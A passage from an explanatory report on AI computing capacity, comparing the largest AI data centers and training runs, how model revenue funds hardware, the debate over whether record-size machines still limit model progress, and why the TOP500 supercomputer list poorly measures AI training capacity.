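| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
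| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

SpaceXAI is the successor to xAI, which built the first Colossus. SpaceXAI's new site has more than seven times the capacity Colossus had in early 2025. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by capacity because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips, which perform less computation per watt than the newest Nvidia chips.

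The order is less certain than the table suggests. Owners publish few details, so Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment and its capacity from the type of chip inside. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That ranking, dated November 6, still put New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's log, *AI data centers updates*, shows the estimate for Abilene doubling from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents within a week, half from new equipment and half from a correction.

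The owner of a large site may also divide it among customers or use it to run finished models, so these figures are upper bounds on what one training run could use.

### The largest known training runs

Outsiders know much less about training runs than about data centers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The table shows some of them, along with Grok 4, which comes from a separate Epoch AI estimate.

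| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | Hardware and length of the run |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Parameters and training tokens |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
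| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Comparison with similar models |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5×10^26 | Company statements |

Only the Llama figure can be derived from numbers its developer published, using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and warns that the estimate for Grok 4 relies on statements from xAI that "are often vague". From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known training run grew about 24-fold in a little over two years, or roughly fourfold a year.

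Epoch AI has not published a larger estimate of training compute for any model released since Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Developers have almost certainly trained larger models since then. Epoch AI reported that Grok-3 was the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP and that the trend implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. SpaceX said that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in a filing to investors quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. If SpaceXAI had used the site's entire June 2026 capacity to train one model for 72 days, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, the training would have used about 5.5×10^27 FLOP, eleven times as much as Grok 4.

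Satellite images can show a data center's new cooling plant, but not what the center's chips are computing. The record of machines therefore extends to late 2026, while the record of training runs largely ends in mid-2025, and nobody outside the companies can check whether training runs are still growing along with the machines.

### How models pay for machines

Money from AI models now pays for much of the growth in machines. In 2019, the leading machines belonged to governments, which bought them for science. Pilz and colleagues trace the shift to commercial funding to the early 2020s, when products such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot showed that companies could sell what a large training run produced. Investors then paid for more chips, developers used them to make better models, and those models attracted more users and more investment.

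AI developers' spending shows how fast this loop has moved. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Some of this money goes to rival developers. Anthropic's customers, for example, are helping to pay for the machine on which a competitor trains Grok. According to the filing quoted by Willison, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites. *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI's profile of the newer site, put the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August 2026. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments would equal that sum in about two and a half years, not counting what SpaceX spends on electricity and staff.

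Most of the spending comes from a few very large companies. According to Pilz and colleagues, Microsoft announced plans in 2025 to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure, and Amazon's cloud division announced plans for more than $100 billion. Much of this money goes into data centers that serve many customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

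### Do machines make models, or does demand make machines?

The loop makes cause and effect hard to separate. Machines and training runs would grow at similar rates if larger machines led to larger models, but also if investors who expected demand for AI paid for both.

The timing suggests that expected demand comes before construction. SpaceXAI's predecessor committed money to Colossus 2 for models that did not yet exist. Contractors began clearing land in February 2025, five months before Grok 4 came out, and the first chips began running that October.

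Summit also shows that producing a model takes more than a fast enough machine. At 40% utilization, it could have done all the computation used to train GPT-4 in 176 days. Its older chips and network might have limited it to half that utilization, but the run would still have taken less than a year. So a machine with the raw speed to train GPT-4 existed in 2019, four years before OpenAI released the model. But the method and the prepared text were missing, and no one was willing to give up the country's best scientific computer for most of a year.

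High demand can't make up for a slow machine. At 40% utilization, training Grok 4 on Summit would have taken more than 11 years. Expected demand determines whether anyone builds a large machine, and the machine then limits how much computation a developer can put into a model within a useful time.

A better test would be a place where demand is strong but something else limits the size of the machines. China comes closest, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips there. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, roughly what the world's largest site had in August 2024. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei is larger, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but the world's largest site had passed that level by early 2025. These Chinese sites are therefore about two years behind.

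Chinese models are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among models with downloadable weights on its index of cybersecurity skills, matching the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The comparison is rough, since it covers one kind of skill, and Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and learn from other developers' published work. Still, it suggests that restricting a country's machines sets back its models much less than the machines themselves. Scaling laws predict a similar pattern. With α at 0.15, using a tenth of the training compute raises the part of the error above the floor by only about 40%, and better methods can make up some of that.

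The evidence supports the view that large machines make large training runs possible. It gives weaker support to the idea that the size of the largest machine determines how good the best model is. For example, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while its spending on research computing rose.

### Power and money

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the first limit reached. In early 2025, when they wrote, no known data center campus used more than a gigawatt. By late 2026, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceeded that, not counting cooling. Epoch AI put the total capacity of the 99 sites it tracked at 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City.

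Builders have so far found ways around the power shortage. To get power quickly, xAI installed natural gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval there was faster. More efficient chips also help. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, so computing per watt at record-setting sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. A gigawatt site still takes about two years to build, so a company that needs more power can't get it at short notice.

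Chip supply is less of a limit for any single site. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest site is growing faster, so it takes a growing share of the supply, but that share is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more computing power than all of Colossus 2 has.

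Money may be harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its estimates that training computation grows fivefold a year and computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together imply that costs rise about 3.4-fold. At 3.5-fold a year, the successor to a run that costs $350 million today would cost $15 billion in three years. Investment in computing infrastructure had already reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, double its share before the boom.

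In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow the difference for a time, and an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But lenders will want to see revenue, which can fall faster than a company can change its building plans. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $15 billion a year at the full rate, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice.

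## The view that the largest machine no longer limits progress

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model it had trained so far. It scored lower on general tests of ability than o1, a smaller model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Some engineers concluded that better models no longer depend on ever larger machines.

### Lockwood's argument

Glenn Lockwood made this case in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (May 2026), the written version of a short talk to specialists in scientific computing. He had worked on the design of AI training clusters at Microsoft and supported the training of a very large model there. He now works for VAST, a data storage vendor with a commercial interest in how AI companies spend their money. He told his audience that the talk mixed fact, extrapolation and opinion, and left them to decide which was which.

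Lockwood's account begins in March 2023, when GPT-4 seemed to show that a larger machine and model would bring a better product. Microsoft spent billions on a new machine to train GPT-4's successor and announced in May 2024 that the machine was ready. OpenAI released the resulting model in February 2025. Lockwood calls it only the "magic" model, but *On GPT-4.5* reports that the launch message for GPT-4.5 used the same word. According to Lockwood, OpenAI deprecated the model in April and shut it down in July, five months after launch.

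Most of this is public record. The claim that GPT-4.5 took the machine's full capability rests on Lockwood's word, which is credible given his job at the time.

Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older machine. He argues that this model and GPT-4.5 came out only months apart, too close together for both to have been trained on the giant machine. Microsoft had not mentioned building a second machine that size, and OpenAI never released a video about how hard the reasoning model was to train, as it had for GPT-4.5. Yet it was the reasoning model that excited people, and Lockwood concludes that "being smarter, not bigger" became the way forward.

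Silence from two companies is weak evidence about which machine OpenAI used. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are better evidence about how OpenAI made the model.

### More ability from the same base

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token and produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. For reasoning models, post-training is mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Math and programming suit this method because a program can check the results.

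In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is the base model's prediction error before any reinforcement learning. Two weeks later, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures Kaplan used, which pair each model's loss with its score on a capability index.

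| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%. GPT-4.5 raised that to about 42%.

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so they very probably share a base model. AI Futures Project had already guessed in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI made its reasoning models by training existing base models further. The first reasoning model therefore needed no new giant pretraining run. This supports the substance of Lockwood's inference, whichever machine OpenAI used.

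Compared with GPT-4o's score, a larger pretraining run added 10 points, while reinforcement learning added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3. Scores also rose across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, although their loss was nearly the same.

Lockwood goes further and says the scaling laws failed at this point, but the evidence is against him. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, as the laws predict for a larger run. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* also compared its benchmark scores with the trend across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months. These models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were trained with similar methods, so they show the effect of extra pretraining compute by itself. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, scored on or above the trend.

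So larger pretraining still worked, but reinforcement learning gave a bigger gain for less money. Developers can also combine the two. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), GPT-4.5 had probably received little effective reinforcement learning. Comparing it with o1 therefore doesn't show what a large base model could do after the same post-training as o1.

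### Longer answers in place of larger models

Reasoning shifts part of the compute from training a model to running it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model that writes ten times as many tokens uses about as much compute per answer as a model ten times its size. The extra tokens let the smaller model try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Its operator can reserve them for hard questions, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every question.

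Running a model also requires much less of any single site than training does. Each answer needs only the few chips that hold one copy of the model and can be computed independently, so a company can spread the work across many ordinary data centers.

Inference can still use an enormous amount of compute in total. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per answer. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, each answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If training the model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, three billion answers would use as much compute as the training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the number of people using OpenAI's products at around a billion, so three such answers per person would be enough. Inference can replace some training compute, but a popular product then needs a great deal of computing capacity every day.

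### The burdens of size

Very large training runs are also hard to carry out. Lockwood describes runs on chips fresh from the production line, connected by new processors, network cards and protocols. Once training began at scale, rare faults that testing had missed produced error messages nobody had seen before. Automatic recovery can't handle undocumented faults, so specialists watched the run around the clock while the company paid for the chips whether they worked or not. A flaw in the data or the model's design can also push a model so far off course, even after weeks of apparently stable training, that the developer has to throw it away.

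A very large model is then expensive to serve. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. Lockwood assumes that OpenAI earned the same margin on both and that GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight H100s, which would mean that GPT-4.5 needed about 120 chips. The assumptions are plausible, but the estimate of 120 chips is doubtful because the price reflects chip time per token, which also depends on speed. A model on 32 chips that produced tokens at a quarter of GPT-4o's rate would cost about as much per token as GPT-4.5.

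High serving costs also make reinforcement learning more expensive, since the model has to generate every attempt. If each token costs 15 times as much, the same budget buys a fifteenth as many attempts. Developers therefore have a strong reason to work out new reasoning methods on a smaller base model first.

Lockwood thinks large machines are still useful for finishing sooner. The developer puts a copy of the model on each group of chips, gives every copy different text, and combines the results after each step. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips could take three days on 100,000, using the same number of chip-hours. If the design is bad, the team finds out within hours and can try another. The speedup is limited because the copies spend time exchanging results and adding more text to each step brings diminishing returns.

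Lockwood's data on about two dozen production runs suggest that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models in hours or days. He does not identify the developers, and a sample that small may well leave out the companies with the largest models.

He explains the giant sites still under construction mostly by sunk cost. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for example, began with a land purchase in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. Sunk cost explains Colossus 2 less well, because work there began months after the first reasoning model appeared, so its owner still saw a use for a record-size machine. That use need not be a giant training run, however, since the owner now rents part of the site to Anthropic.

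### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a leading developer choosing a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the choice to cost and time.

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. With new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. If the developer spends the $2 million on the new methods, $20 million of pretraining is enough for the same performance. This tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

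OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which cost more on a large model. It also takes many good practice problems, which people need time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI took post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

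A shortage of chips was also a factor. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run that continued the trend of earlier GPT models would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, occupying around half of those chips for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve customers and run experiments. On this account, hardware still limited OpenAI, but a method that needed less compute happened to be available while the company waited for more chips.

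The best models from some other companies, like OpenAI's, stayed fairly small. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded that level without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

Epoch AI expected the savings to run out. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and the next tripling would double the compute needed for the whole run. According to an estimate in a 2025 comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, Grok 4, and possibly GPT-5, had almost reached that point. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but no published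 compute figure shows whether the forecast was right.

### How laboratories divide their computing capacity

A model's final training run usually takes only a small share of a laboratory's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, about half of it on research and training and the rest on serving users. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training that year.

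Epoch AI has also estimated how much capacity five leading developers had for all these purposes at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
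| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The companies rank differently by total capacity than by largest single site. SpaceXAI now has the largest single data center but probably had the least total capacity. OpenAI probably had the most, spread over many rented sites, and its capacity grew about 17-fold in two years.

Total capacity may therefore matter more than the largest machine. A developer with more chips can test more ideas, train its models on more practice problems and serve more customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls the growth of computing capacity the key physical trend behind AI progress and says this growth is unlikely to continue at its current pace without dramatic economic change.

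Capacity does not reliably predict which company has the best model, though. Anthropic ranked third in capacity, with about two-thirds of OpenAI's, a few months before it announced the most striking advance of early 2026.

### Anthropic's statement about its own runs

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a December 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that many used considerably less and that Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The models under 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the state of the art.

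This is the strongest evidence for the view that the largest machine no longer limits progress. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, released in February 2025, is more than four times as high. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could complete 10^26 FLOP in about a day. Half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 could have completed the same computation in two and a half days, or about 150 times in a year. These models didn't need a record-size machine, and most of Anthropic's research capacity must have gone to something other than the models' final training runs.

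The figure leaves out the experiments that made such efficient runs possible and the compute used for any larger model that helped with the training. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI notes that nobody has settled whether to count the large model's training compute.

### The reply from the Mythos class

Anthropic said only "most", and any exceptions are probably its most capable models. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release, citing a "large increase in capabilities" in the system card, its safety report on the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that, on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmark scores, the model advanced in two months by more than the earlier trend would have produced in eight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model could handle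 tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure.

If Anthropic achieved this by combining a much larger base model with good reinforcement learning, then GPT-4.5 failed because it had too little post-training, and model size still matters a great deal.

Later releases in the Mythos class also weaken the argument from serving costs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes two versions of one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general sale and costs an estimated 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Hardware has also changed since GPT-4.5. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 closely linked chips with about 20 times the memory of an eight-chip H100 server, so a model that was awkward to serve in early 2025 may be practical now.

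The estimates of the models' size are much less certain than the measurements of their ability. Anthropic has not published the training compute of any Mythos model. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from prices and chip specifications, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is compatible with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Because of the same statement, he considered lowering his estimate for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models from 3×10^26 FLOP to a quarter of that, and he cut his forecast for a leading model of 2027 from 6×10^27 to 1.5×10^27 FLOP. The estimate for Mythos could easily be wrong by the same factor of four.

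Nesov tentatively assumes that training Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP. At that figure, the first Colossus, a machine from early 2025, could have trained it in about 43 days at 16-bit precision, even though the model would be larger than its predecessors. The Mythos class therefore supports the case for large models more than the case for record-size machines.

### What would decide the question

OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining has recently become important again. Loss barely changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for an improvement in GPT-4.5, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 on (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, in which loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and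 by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in about two months.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's belief that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, which is equivalent to better prediction of text. That contradicts Lockwood's belief that the era of pretraining is over. But a developer can reduce loss by using more computation or better methods, and only more computation needs a larger machine. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 have about the same effect as tripling training compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

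The data also have weaknesses. They cover 13 models, tested on a small sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Better evidence would come from comparing models trained before and after a large increase in machine size, if their developer published the training compute and measured ability of each. Ideally, the developer would train both models with the same method, say at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and give them comparable reinforcement learning. A large difference in ability would mean that machine size still limits progress, while a small one would support Lockwood's view.

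Anthropic could come close to this by publishing the training compute of its Opus and Mythos models, and SpaceXAI could do the same for Grok 4 and Grok 5. Another opportunity may come in 2027, since according to Nesov, Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run until January, and he expects it to produce a model larger than Fable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked OpenAI for something simpler, the same chart of loss plotted against training compute instead of dates.

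## Does the TOP500 list measure capacity for AI training?

Outsiders know little about companies' training runs, so the size of the machines is often the best evidence they have. The TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993, is the longest public record of machine speed. It is a good record of scientific computing, but most of the largest AI machines are missing from it, and it ranks the machines it does list by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

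### How a machine gets on the list

Under the TOP500 (2026) call for participation, owners and manufacturers can submit a machine's HPL benchmark score twice a year, along with its location, its memory, and the number and type of its processors. The organizers accept only general-purpose machines that will stay in use, and they exclude any assembled just to rank highly. They check a random sample of entries by contacting the sites. Submission is voluntary, and Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, describe the scores as self-reported "with almost no independent checks".

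HPL times the solution of a large system of linear equations, written Ax = b. A is a square table of n × n numbers, b is a list of n known numbers, and the computer has to find the n unknowns in x. It first splits A into two triangular tables, a step called LU factorization. Triangular systems are easy to solve, because one equation contains a single unknown, the next contains that one and one more, and so on. Nearly all the work lies in the factorization, so the score is approximately:

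**HPL score = (2/3 × n³) / time in seconds**

Owners usually choose n so that the table nearly fills the machine's memory. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the benchmark and has long helped organize the list, writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) that n was 37,647,359 in the run that put the Chinese machine LineShine at the top. At 8 bytes per number, the table took up 11.3 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. Solving the system took about 3.6×10^22 FLOP and four and a half hours. The example training run from earlier sections, at 5×10^26 FLOP, needs 14,000 times as many operations.

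The rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout. They forbid using shortcuts to multiply matrices, solving the system at low precision and then refining the answer, and emulating 64-bit arithmetic with integers. Such emulation is one way a recent AI chip can make up for its weak 64-bit circuits. These restrictions keep scores comparable across machines and decades. Glenn Lockwood, the former Microsoft engineer who argued that AI no longer needs giant machines, objects in *SC'25 recap* (2025) that emulation can produce an equally accurate answer much faster.

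### A test with low-precision arithmetic

A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows low-precision arithmetic that HPL forbids. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) explain in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that the machine first factorizes the table at low precision, usually 16 bits, which quickly gives a rough solution. It then measures how far that solution misses b, uses the rough factors to compute a correction, and repeats these steps until the answer is as accurate as HPL requires. Each correction takes far less work than the factorization.

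The HPL-MxP score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, including the time spent on corrections. Dividing a machine's HPL-MxP score by its HPL score therefore shows how much it gains from low precision. In June 2026, this ratio was 9.2 for El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and 3.6 for LineShine.

HPL-MxP uses the kind of arithmetic that AI training uses, but it tests a machine on one large algebra problem. It does not involve feeding in text, updating a model's parameters, or running for months. Its rules also allowed one machine to be ranked twice. According to Lockwood, the Japanese research institute AIST ran the test on its ABCI 3.0 machine at both 16 and 8 bits, and the machine took sixth and tenth place at the same time.

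### The list of November 2026

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has led the last two lists with an HPL score of 2.198 exaflop/s. It runs entirely on CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, and has no accelerator chips such as the H100. El Capitan (1.809 exaflop/s), Frontier (1.353) and Aurora (1.012), all in the United States, come next, and Germany's JUPITER Booster (1.000) is fifth. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the order was different on HPL-MxP in June. El Capitan led with 16.7 exaflop/s, followed by Aurora with 11.6, Frontier with 11.4 and LineShine with 7.92.

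The November list barely changed from June. TOP500 (2026) reported the same top ten and 27 new systems, the fewest ever. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the combined score of all 500 machines as 19.57 exaflop/s, 4.4% more than in June. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in twelfth place with 0.34 exaflop/s.

AI data centers probably explain part of the slowdown. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they are absorbing new hardware. Lockwood described the same competition a year earlier. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had then been shipping in volume for most of a year but were only starting to appear on the list. He thinks scientific centers have to wait until Nvidia has filled the cloud companies' orders. In November 2025, Erich Strohmaier, another of the list's organizers,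 was more cautious about the cause, saying that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason".

### The example training run on listed machines

The ranking is a poor guide to AI training capacity, even for the machines on the list. The table gives the time each machine would need for the training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilization of its 16-bit peak and that the whole machine works on nothing else.

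| Machine | Rank, November 2026 | HPL score (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 2.198 | 11 | 3.6 years |
| El Capitan | 2 | 1.809 | 44 | 11 months |
| Eagle (Microsoft) | 7 | 0.561 | about 12.5 | 3.2 years |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 0.442 | 2.1 | 19 years |
| Colossus (xAI) | not listed | none | 200 | 72 days |

El Capitan has 22% of the 16-bit speed of Colossus, according to Pilz and colleagues, so it would need four to five times as long for the same training run. LineShine ranks above El Capitan on the TOP500 but would take four times as long as El Capitan to do that run. LineShine's processors are only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, while for the H100 the ratio is about 15. Eagle, which uses H100s, has a quarter of LineShine's HPL score but probably a slightly higher 16-bit speed, estimated by multiplying Eagle's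 64-bit peak by the H100's ratio.

The run would take more than 14 years if estimated from LineShine's published 64-bit peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, and 3.6 years if estimated from its 16-bit peak. The shorter estimate may be too optimistic. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* puts the machine's AI training performance at 1.54 exaflop/s, about a seventh of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, the run would take ten years. Dongarra describes LineShine as a machine for both science and AI, whereas Lockwood calls it a traditional 64-bit machine for simulation. The hardware figures fit Lockwood's description better.

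The list would mislead even if every AI company took part. The 200,000 chips in Colossus have a combined 64-bit peak of about 13.4 exaflop/s. If Colossus reached 66% of its peak on HPL, as Eagle did, it would score 8.9 exaflop/s, four times LineShine's result and nearly half the current total for all 500 machines.

A newer and larger AI machine could score much lower on HPL than Colossus. A site with the same capacity as Colossus 2, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, built entirely from Nvidia's B300 chips would need roughly 580,000 of them, assuming they run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The B300 is slow at 64 bits, so the site's 64-bit peak would be only 0.7 exaflop/s, a quarter of LineShine's. The site would have more than seven times the 16-bit speed of Colossus but at best a thirteenth of its HPL score. As AI companies replace their H100s with such chips, HPL scores will become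 even less informative about training.

### Why the two kinds of machine grew apart

Pilz and colleagues compare leading AI machines, which grew 2.5-fold a year, with the top TOP500 machine, which grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. At those rates, the AI machines would grow 240-fold in six years and the TOP500 leader ninefold.

The lower rate comes from Benhari and colleagues, who found that HPL scores doubled every 1.87 years on average. They do not make clear whether this describes the top machine or the whole list, and it looks too low for the top machine over the full period. The first leader scored about 60 billion FLOP/s in 1993, and Frontier scored 1.194×10^18 thirty years later, an increase of 1.75-fold a year. But growth slowed after 2013. China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place in 2016 with 0.093 exaflop/s, and LineShine's score ten years later is 24 times as high,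 an increase of 1.37-fold a year. The leading AI machines grew much faster than any of these rates.

Pilz and colleagues give two likely reasons. AI chips improved faster than CPUs because designers could build them around one operation, multiplying large matrices. Companies also raised their spending very quickly, while governments, which paid for most of the machines that shaped the TOP500, raised theirs slowly.

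Budgets probably matter more than the choice of chips, since public laboratories buy AI chips too. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 16-bit speed of the leading company-owned AI machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading machines owned by governments and universities grew 1.9-fold. Over six years, this difference compounds to a factor of about eight.

In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Machines with mixed ownership make up the rest. The true shift may be larger, because governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do.

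The distinction between public and company machines may become less clear again. Lockwood describes plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 accelerator chips that Argonne National Laboratory announced with Nvidia and Oracle. He suspects that in such partnerships the laboratory will provide land and power, and the cloud company will own the machine and sell part of its capacity. If he is right, the largest machine at a national laboratory could be a commercial AI data center.

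### Who is missing

Lockwood writes that AI and cloud companies "never really started submitting" to the TOP500. Microsoft did enter its Eagle system, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* names Nvidia, SoftBank and the cloud provider Nebius among the companies with listed systems. But none of the five largest AI sites known in late 2026 is in the top ten, although any of them with H100-type chips would be fast enough to rank there.

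The TOP500 list leaves out much of the capacity for AI training. If every machine on it gained as much from low precision as SoftBank's CHIE-4, which had the largest gain in June (24.4-fold), the 500 machines would together reach about 480 exaflop/s. Colossus 2 alone would reach about 580 exaflop/s at 16 bits and 40% utilization.

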